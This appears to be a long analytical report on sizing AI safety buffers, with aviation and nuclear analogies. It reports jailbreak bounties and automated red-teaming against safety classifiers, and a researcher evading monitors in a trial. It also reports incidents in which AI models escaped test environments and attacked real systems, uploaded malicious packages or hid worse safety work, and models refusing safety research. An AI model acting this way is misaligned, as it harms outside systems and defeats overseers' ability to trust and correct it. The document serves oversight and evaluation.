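METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3, working alone, beat 94% of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in the laboratory trial, novices using models of about that generation benefited only modestly.

The manager's best argument is that the true danger point for novices may be higher than the experts' score of 80. If that score comes from written questions, the experts may have overestimated what a novice can do with the answers. He could test this in a laboratory trial with a model that scores about 70. If the top of the uplift interval stayed below a limit he had set beforehand, he could justify using some of the 8 points that cover the experts' error.

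But the argument applies only to novices, because a lack of laboratory skills seems to have limited the participants in 2025. Anthropic has run trials with biologists who hold doctorates, but these tested planning on paper, not laboratory work. With Claude Opus 4.5, the biologists did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a later trial with 33 people, average scores rose from 0.37 to 0.64, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Hands-on trials before 2026 had ten participants or fewer, as Hong and colleagues point out, so the danger from skilled users remains largely unmeasured.

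### How long safeguards hold out

Developers test their safeguards by hiring people to attack them (*red-teaming*) or by offering rewards to anyone who gets past them (a *bug bounty*). The attackers usually look for a *universal jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that works on many dangerous questions.

In Anthropic's tests, its first classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 the company opened a protected demonstration model to outside attackers for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model, and four teams earned $55,000 in rewards. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts more than 3,700 hours of human attempts to defeat these classifiers, only one of which fully succeeded. The institute then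 defeated them with a fully automated method.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that human testers found no universal jailbreak of a newer version in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. By the rule of three, this rules out a success rate above about one in every 570 hours. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled attackers working 40-hour weeks would put in 4,000 hours a week and find about seven universal jailbreaks. The true rate may be far lower, but a 1,700-hour test is too short to show that.

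Automation has since made hours of human testing a poor measure of safety. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a bounty in which people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking Anthropic's biology filters. They found a serious bypass for one of eight test questions and weaker bypasses for three others.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had compared its bounties with Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on Claude, on the same eight questions and three generations of filters. Anvil beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and filter and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours. A developer that had relied on its filters holding for seven weeks would now have to notice and fix a weakness within a day or two.

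Anthropic's system had help that outsiders lack, including a strong Claude model with its own safeguards switched off. An outsider could remove the safeguards from an openly published model, but such models are weaker, and Anvil generally did better with stronger models. Anthropic's result is therefore an early warning of what outsiders may manage as open models improve. Human testers are still useful, as they found 18 kinds of attack that the system missed, compared with six that only the system found.

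The results for cyberattacks depend heavily on what counts as success. Two teams of outside experts used more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for two recent Claude models. Getting past the safeguards on a single task is easier. Outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and protected model and reported succeeding in 11. Anthropic applied a stricter rule and discounted nine of these because the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work. Under that rule, Anthropic's own system succeeded in all 24 combinations, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to first get past the safeguards.

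The strict rule makes sense for judging one model's filters, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it. The experts' 11 successes are therefore more relevant to the buffer against a cyberattack than the two that Anthropic accepted. The safeguards did slow the automated system, which needed 1,000 to 10,000 messages for most tasks with them on and 100 to 1,000 with them off. Sending the extra messages could exhaust a person but would delay an automated system by only hours.

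Anthropic has some evidence that these tests predict what happens in real use. After it improved the filters that keep Claude's private reasoning hidden, extracting that reasoning in tests took about three times as many requests. Among real attempts on one model, the success rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1%. Other defences changed in the same period, so the drop can't be attributed to the filters alone, and the result may not hold for advice on weapons.

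Testing how well a filter blocks misuse does not show whether the filter is running. Anthropic's biology filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the logs, according to The Next Web. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a model search the chats, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely. A developer could look for such gaps by regularly sending test requests through every route to its models and checking that the filters catch them.

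Government testers provide some independent evidence. Anthropic has given American and British government testers access to its systems and used the universal jailbreaks they found to improve its filters. Other outsiders have less influence. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to them but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A lack of published failures is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works.

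Even excellent results from safeguard tests would not justify raising the manager's trigger from 50 to 70. The trigger determines when the safeguards start, and he has less reason to delay them if they are strong and cheap. The results could justify changing the safeguards themselves, for example by dropping a second filter that adds little to the first.

### The new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's revision of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows that a threshold's wording can determine whether a model crosses it when trials have left that question open. The older wording covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold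 Clarification* records that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification.

The new wording changed what Anthropic could conclude. According to The Next Web, the company's August risk report said that its models might give significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, a reader could reasonably have decided that the models had crossed the old threshold, or at least that Anthropic could not rule this out.

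Anthropic said it changed the wording to fit the threat of concern more closely, and that reason may be sound. A team that already has good virologists might gain only convenience from a model that can't replace them. But Anthropic cites no measurement in its public log, and its trials with biologists showed substantial gains in planning, which fits the old wording better than the new one. A trial with small expert teams, including laboratory work, could have tested whether a model's help matters even when it can't fully replace an expert.

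The change probably had little immediate effect on safety. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have applied the wider protections already described, identified the most worrying routes to a weapon and advised policymakers on early detection. According to gentic.news, the company introduced protections against novel weapons for Mythos 5 even though it judged the model to be below the new threshold. The models may therefore have kept most of the protection, but it now depends more on Anthropic's choice than on its rule. The same article argues that when measurement is weak, a threshold of this kind is biased towards finding that a model has not crossed it, and suggests adding intermediate warning levels.

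### Holding back the Mythos models

Anthropic was more cautious about the cyber risk from its Mythos-class models. It delayed general access until it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime, it used the models with selected partners to find flaws in important software through Project Glasswing. The delay was a temporary safety margin, like the traffic restrictions on British box girder bridges while engineers checked the designs.

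Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months. On one academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 by hand. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts see repairing flaws as the real bottleneck.

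A head start helps defenders only when they repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. The share of serious flaws fixed in widely used software would be a better guide to when to end such a delay than the number of flaws found. The strength of the safeguards matters too, and the evidence about them has become less reassuring. The expert teams spent 225 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the automated system broke through individual tasks in hours.

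It is harder to show that the delay prevented attacks. Anthropic (2026) reviewed notable misuse that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Only one case, which concerned illicit copying, involved Mythos-class models or the related Fable models. A successful restriction would produce this pattern, but so would limited access alone. The review also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected and chose to describe.

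Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticised Anthropic for giving no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. She also argued that withholding the model prevented outside experts from checking the company's claims. Delaying a release does make outside checking harder, though a developer can reduce this problem by giving independent testers access before anyone else.

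Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic let more vetted security professionals test its strongest models with fewer safeguards. This is a narrower change than weakening the safeguards for all users, but it relies partly on vetting to prevent misuse, so developers have to test the vetting as well. Many of the firms that screened Anthropic's contractors could not have stopped even a low-skilled attacker, and a few contractors exploited a flaw that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

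### The cost of too much caution

Safeguards also block legitimate work, and the people who do it tend to resemble attackers. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the model behind its red-teaming system, they blocked 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Every session was an authorised safety test. Safeguards this strict would shut out many of the people trying to improve them unless vetted users were exempt.

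Average figures can hide this burden. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers flagged 0.38% of ordinary traffic and that the newer ones flag 0.05%. If biology made up 1% of the traffic and attracted almost all the flags, the earlier classifiers would have interrupted about 38% of biologists' exchanges and the newer ones about 5%. The 1% is hypothetical, but a developer could measure the real share and report flag rates for researchers separately.

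Flag rates don't measure how much an interruption matters. A student may rephrase a question, while a vaccine laboratory may lose days or switch to a less careful developer's model. Some flags are correct, but if only one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, at least 98% of the newer filter's flags fall on harmless exchanges.

The newer classifiers are a good example of a justified reduction in an AI safety buffer. They flag about 87% less traffic than the earlier ones and add less than a fortieth as much computation as another recent design, yet they resisted human attackers better than any other system in the same tests. Anthropic reduced the burden on users by making the classifiers more accurate, much as engineers saved steel by calculating better. Automated attacks may still defeat these classifiers, but that would be a reason to improve them rather than return to the older, less accurate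 ones.

The table lists the evidence that could support a change, and assumes that models keep improving at roughly their recent pace.

| Evidence | Part of the buffer it bears on | Result that would support a reduction | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Error in the estimate of where danger begins for novices | Top of the uplift interval is below a limit set in advance | When a clearly stronger model appears, often within months |
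| Trial on a computer | Abilities that testers fail to draw out | People trained to use the model do little better than the control group | At the next model or major new tool |
| Trial with experts | Error in the estimate of where danger begins for skilled teams | Top of the interval is below the limit, with laboratory work included | When a clearly stronger model appears |
| Bug bounties and human red-teaming | Safeguards that attackers can defeat | No serious failure after more effort than attackers could make before the developer responds | When the model, the filters or the known attacks change |
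| Automated red-teaming | Safeguards that attackers can defeat quickly | A serious failure takes longer to find than the developer needs to notice and repair it | When a stronger attacking model becomes available |
| Test requests sent through every route | Safeguards that are switched off | The filters catch all of them | At any change to access, so the tests must be continuous |
| Flaws repaired during a delay | Time before general access | Defenders have fixed most serious flaws in widely used software | When a stronger model can find new flaws |
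| Flag rates for legitimate users | None, since they measure cost | Fewer false alarms with equal resistance to attack, which supports a new filter but not a later trigger | When the filter or its users change |

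## Evidence about a model's own conduct

The trials and attacks described so far measured what people could do with a model. A developer also has to judge what a model might do on its own, because models now work for hours with access to code, accounts and sometimes the internet. A model is *misaligned* if it tends to act against its developer's intentions. Developers test for misalignment with alignment assessments, which put a model in tempting or awkward situations and record what it does.

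A model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name, and change its behaviour. A good result can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the test. Tests of steel don't have this problem, because a beam bends the same way under a test load as under traffic.

Suppose the manager also asks to switch off one of the two monitoring systems that watch the company's model while it works on research code overnight. His reason is that the model behaved well in all 2,000 of its tests. Before the tests, his colleagues thought there was a 10% chance that the model had a serious hidden fault. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the tests expose any such fault unless the model recognises them as tests. It also assumes that the model recognises all of them or none, because one team wrote them in one style.

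| Chance that a faulty model recognises the tests | Chance of a hidden fault after 2,000 good results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

Another 20,000 tests in the same style would not change these numbers. The manager first needs evidence about how often the model recognises tests and what it does when it recognises one.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation may do something harmful, believing nobody will be hurt. A fixed correction that assumes recognition makes models look safer could therefore shift the results in the wrong direction.

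METR (2026), an outside reviewer, raised this problem in March, before the incidents of summer 2026. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's recognition of tests might weaken the alignment assessment.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company's argument that this risk is low has four main parts:

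- The models probably can't carry out harmful plans without leaving signs that Anthropic's monitoring would catch. Anthropic calls the ability to do so "covert capabilities".
- Alignment assessments found no severe misalignment running through the models' behaviour.
- Anthropic had not seen such misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways.
- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

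A lack of bad signs in the assessments or in earlier models is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden them. This is hard to test, since a model that could hide misconduct might also hide its ability to do so. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower arguments, two of which reach only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they can fail separately. But the arguments from earlier models and from alignment assessments would both fail if models could hide misconduct.

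The case for mitigation depends on a similar assumption, that a monitor's misses are independent. A model would probably have to misbehave several times to cause a catastrophe, which gives monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose it makes five attempts, monitors cover 80% of the places where it might act, and they catch half of what they see. If each attempt is independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. But if the model's reasoning either fools the monitor every time or never does, with equal probability, the chance of missing all five is about 50%.

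Anthropic's overall rating of sabotage risk has risen during 2026. In February it called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, in a report on Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the August report, it raised the rating to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic attributed that increase to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

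### Why METR agreed

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but its main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and it relied less on safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

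The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions.

A margin that depends on limited capability shrinks as models improve, without anyone proposing to reduce it. In a simple model, the chance of a catastrophe is the product of three numbers:

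chance of harm = chance the model tries × chance it is able to succeed × chance the safeguards fail

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model attempts something harmful, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is able to succeed, and a 1 in 2 chance that safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 20,000. If a later model has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to succeed and nothing else changes, the risk rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 200. To restore the old level, the developer would have to make the combined chance of an attempt and a safeguard failure a hundred times smaller. These figures are invented, but anyone who accepts the present risk because models are weak should say what will replace that protection.

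METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied on models' limited capabilities and on experience with earlier models. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it grew eightfold in the year between the two reviews. METR also found it plausible that the July models had already passed Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold.

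As this margin shrinks, safety would have to depend more on the model's good conduct or on strong monitoring, but neither is getting easier to establish. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Tests that reached real systems

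In the summer of 2026, AI companies learned how some of their models behaved when a test environment failed to contain them. Engineers would call this in-service data, since it shows how something performs under real conditions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

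Anthropic's models didn't need to break out. An outside partner had built exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a longer assessment of what its models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
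- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the case from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task.

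The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a separate case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to add harmful code to a piece of open-source software. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

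#### What the testers had expected

Anthropic had not expected conduct this serious, and the institute told Cyber Daily that the extent and severity went beyond what it had anticipated. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of it, and the company had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people.

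An outside test that spring had looked more reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four frontier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case, though models often refused to do the research. That result may well have been right about research sabotage, but the institute could not infer from it what a model would do in a cyber exercise with no solution.

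The January incident also shows that a clean record can mislead. It happened before Anthropic published its February rating of "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but not the set containing the incident. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found nothing else as severe.

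The incident rate depends on which transcripts a developer counts. The first search found six harmful runs in 141,000, or about one in 23,500. The wider search found seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A developer could quote any of these rates for much the same conduct. The 80% figure is the most useful for deciding how far to trust the model when a barrier fails.

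#### Whether the environment was to blame

Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. According to a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz lists, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, though it later backed away from the letter. The argument has some force, because the models had been told that everything was simulated, and Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

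A safety margin in a model's conduct matters most when another defence has failed. Anthropic's staff didn't plan for an open network, just as the engineers at the Hyatt Regency didn't plan for a badly changed connection. Models responded differently to this error. The research model stopped when it realised the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

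Some of the evidence is reassuring. Anthropic found that its models kept to their assigned tasks, did not coordinate and did not try to hide what they had done. It also found that Claude Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. There is therefore little reason to widen the margin for ordinary users of a protected model, but there is reason to widen it for agents that work without those filters, because the consequences were worse than testers had assumed and the assessments had given no warning.

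Anthropic added protection for such agents. It paused some evaluations and training, and built a system that blocks an attempted escape before the action takes place. It also asked outside testers to confirm before each exercise that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution.

### Whether newer models behave better

In the recreated exercise, Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its own incident, it also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often stated that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

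Test recognition alone could produce a fall of this size. Suppose the newer models were no safer than Mythos 5 but recognised the test in five runs out of eight and behaved well in those. They would misbehave in 80% of the other runs, which is 30% of all runs.

Anthropic's results don't fit that explanation neatly. Its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so recognising the simulation seems to have been associated with worse behaviour in those runs. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding alignment training reduced it in an experiment. These findings support the view that training helped, though the company warns that results from a simulation may not apply to the real world.

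A tester could also change one clue at a time and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real led it to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. A developer that wants credit for safer conduct should run this comparison on the newer models and publish how often they attack at each level of realism.

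### Predictions that others can score

A developer could publish a numerical prediction before releasing a model and let someone else score it. For example, the developer might predict that the model will attack a system outside its task in at most 5% of runs, in exercises that outside testers write later. If the model then attacked in 30 of 100 runs, the prediction would clearly be wrong, because even ten or more attacks would happen less than 3% of the time if it were right.

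Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" give no number that anyone could score this way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean only that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

OpenAI's forecasts of everyday misbehaviour, described earlier, come closest to the evidence needed. They were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, which shows that a developer can check its predictions when a fault is common enough to count. They do not show how well anyone can predict a determined attack on an outside system.

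Scored predictions would also help a developer size its buffer. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 test runs and three times in 10,000 similar real ones, the real rate is three times the test rate. The buffer should allow for at least that gap, and the developer can reduce the allowance if later models show a smaller gap.

### Trials with planted faults

Assessment methods can also be tested on a model with a fault planted by another team. In a trial that Anthropic published in 2025, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. Because all four teams studied the same model, the trial showed that the methods could find one particular fault but did not measure how often they would find others.

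Anthropic ran a larger but unblinded experiment in 2026, training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The released models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations did not misbehave to the same degree. The tests can therefore detect an obvious fault, but the researchers knew what they had planted and the model did little to hide it.

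Outsiders have also tested monitoring directly. METR (2026) describes a trial in which one of its researchers, acting as a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, got past the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

A useful trial would need many more faults. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 90% of planted faults, a team would have to catch 29 in a row. Anthropic's wider search of transcripts found all four known incidents again, but four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47% at the same confidence level.

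A clean assessment is stronger evidence when the method detects more faults. If the manager's colleagues initially put the chance of a hidden fault at 10%, a clean result from a method that catches 90% of faults lowers that estimate to 1.1%. A clean result from a method that catches 47% lowers it only to 5.6%.

Some of the models with planted faults should behave well whenever they recognise a test, since a method that finds only obvious faults would pass an easier trial. The set should also include sound models, so that a team can't score well by declaring every model faulty. Planted faults may still be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in training, so a developer should treat the detection rate as an upper estimate.

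### Methods that fail for different reasons

Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 incident shows why one method is not enough to explain a model's conduct. In July the company concluded, mainly from its models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had used several other methods and thought the written reasoning was biased towards that belief.

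| Method | What it suggested about Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's written reasoning | It believed it was in a simulation |
| Showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence alone | The evidence looked much more real than the model had allowed |
| Changing the evidence and running the model again | Believing in a simulation was not the main reason for the attack |
| Asking the model follow-up questions | Inconsistent answers, with more admission of possible harm when the model was told that outsiders would not see them |
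| Examining activity inside the model | Weak signs that its statements were more confident than its internal state |

The five methods gave fairly consistent evidence that the written reasoning was not a full explanation, but one company applied them all to the same incident, and two rely on the model's self-reports. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and it has since given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

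Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss 20% of faults, both will miss only 4% when their failures are independent, but 20% when the same trick defeats both. In one of Anthropic's own checks, monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably.

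Training may also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach models to hide what they are doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report describes both this kind of pressure and a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

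Whether the manager should switch off one of his two monitors therefore depends on what they read. If both read the model's reasoning, the second may add little, but he should replace it with one that checks the model's actions. If they already work in different ways, his 2,000 good test results don't justify removing either. To justify that, he would need a trial in which one monitor alone caught nearly all the planted faults, including those in models that recognised the tests.

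## Approving a smaller buffer and reversing the decision

Once a developer has evidence for a smaller buffer, someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough and what would trigger a return to the old buffer. American aviation and nuclear regulators have made similar decisions for decades. The aviation regulator has had to reverse one, and the nuclear regulator once approved a delay that turned out to be dangerous.

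### Twin-engine airliners

In 1953 American regulators told airlines to keep twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow twin-engine aircraft 120 minutes, which opened most North Atlantic routes to them. It issued rules for 180 minutes in 1988, and some aircraft now have approval for more than 300 minutes.

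The FAA ties each limit to how often engines shut down in flight. The table gives its main limits in shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

| Longest diversion | Highest rate for the aircraft type worldwide | Highest rate for one airline |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once airlines have made the required fixes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

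A simple formula shows why the rate matters so much. If each engine has a chance r of stopping in any hour, and the longest diversion takes T hours, the chance of losing both engines is roughly:

chance per hour of flight = 2r × rT

The calculated risk is about 1 in 100 million for a 120-minute diversion at a rate of 0.05, and it falls to about 1 in 420 million for a 180-minute diversion at a rate of 0.02. By this formula, cutting the rate from 0.05 to 0.02 could have justified a diversion more than six times as long at the same risk, but the FAA extended the limit by only half.

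Regulators could work this way because shutdowns are common enough to count. An aircraft type that seeks approval on its service record needs at least 250,000 engine-hours, which would include about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airliner can normally land safely on its other engine, so engineers could learn from shutdowns without waiting for a crash. AI developers can't rely on counting catastrophes either, but they can measure how many points a second team adds to a test score or how long a broken filter goes unnoticed.

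The formula assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983, mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. At one point over the sea no engine was running, and the crew landed only after restarting one. Under current rules, airlines must avoid working on the same critical system in both engines of a twin-engine plane during one visit. If they can't, they must use different mechanics or closer supervision, and check the work.

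An airline that exceeds its rate doesn't automatically lose its approval, but it must look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA can also shorten the limit itself. In April 2018 it cut the limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, because engineers had found that compressor blades could crack. If one engine stopped, the other would have to run at high power for hours, which could make its own blades fail. The FAA acted on this analysis without waiting for an aircraft to lose both engines.

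### Changes at nuclear plants

Each American nuclear plant has a licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments under which it may operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998 to explain how a plant can use risk calculations to support a change. The change should satisfy five principles:

- It complies with current regulations, unless the plant is openly asking for an exemption.
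- It keeps several independent layers of protection, which engineers call defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The plant monitors the effects afterwards.

The guide defines "small" using the calculated chance that the reactor's core will suffer serious damage in a year of operation. The NRC will normally consider an increase of less than 1 in a million. It will consider an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000, but it won't normally consider anything larger. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter.

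A plant could stay within these limits and still accumulate risk. Five changes that add 0.9 in a million apiece would each count as very small but together add 4.5 in a million. The guide therefore calls for operators to assess each change in light of earlier ones. Operators have used this approach to extend the interval between full leak tests of the containment building from ten years to fifteen.

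The risk calculation is only one of the five principles, and a plant can't use a low risk estimate to excuse a missing layer of protection. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within one in a million, but a developer can still show which other protections remain after the buffer shrinks and what it will monitor.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how the process can fail. In autumn 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant shut down by the end of the year so inspectors could check its reactor vessel for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure.

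The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the decision in 2004. It found that the NRC had no guidance for shutdowns and had used its guidance on licence changes instead. It also found that the agency hadn't always followed that guidance and had mostly failed to record how it applied it. The risk estimate was too low, but it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. A written procedure gives little protection if people can depart from it without explaining why.

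### Six steps for cutting an AI buffer

An AI developer could combine the two systems into one procedure:

1. Name the part of the buffer to cut, such as the allowance for weak elicitation, and leave the other parts alone.
2. State the evidence for that part and the date or event at which it expires. If nobody renews the evidence, the old buffer returns.
3. Give an outside reviewer the raw results, and wait for the review before deciding.
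4. Cut in steps, with at least one full round of tests between them.
5. Monitor the quantities that justified the cut.
6. Write down in advance which results will restore the old buffer, who will restore it and how quickly.

Reversing a buffer cut is harder for AI than for aircraft. The FAA can order an airline to fly a shorter route at short notice. If an AI developer moves a trigger back, the models it released in the meantime still lack the safeguards that the old trigger would have required. The developer therefore has to keep those safeguards ready and be able to apply them to models already in use. It can't recall published model weights, so a cut that leads to their release is permanent.

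### A proposal to cut a buffer from sixfold to threefold

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer keeps a sixfold buffer in effective compute and a team proposes to halve it. The developer sized the buffer with the earlier formula, aiming for 95% confidence that no model would pass the feared level before the next test. Models advance up to twofold between tests, testers miss a 1.5-fold gain on average, and another factor of 2 covers variation in elicitation and forecasts. Multiplying these factors gives 6.

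| Part of the buffer | Now | Team's claim | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average gain that testers miss | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Allowance for scatter | 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Time to notice a failed safeguard | None | None | 1.2 |
| Buffer needed | 6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The proposal mostly passes the first step, because the team says which parts have shrunk. The team also cites two years without an incident, but the reviewer strikes this out because that record doesn't reduce any of the parts.

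The evidence is mixed. Test records show that the developer now tests after every 1.5-fold advance. A second team made 30 attempts to beat the original testers and found an average gain of a factor of 1.2, with less scatter than before. But the claim that forecasts have improved depends on three that happened to be close, so the reviewer keeps the old figure for forecast scatter. She also adds a factor of 1.2 because staff could take a month to notice that a filter was off, and at ninefold growth a year, models advance by about that much in a month.

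The original proposal also fails the second step because it gives no expiry date. The team corrects this by having the elicitation evidence lapse after six months, or earlier if someone publishes a major new technique for getting more capability out of a finished model.

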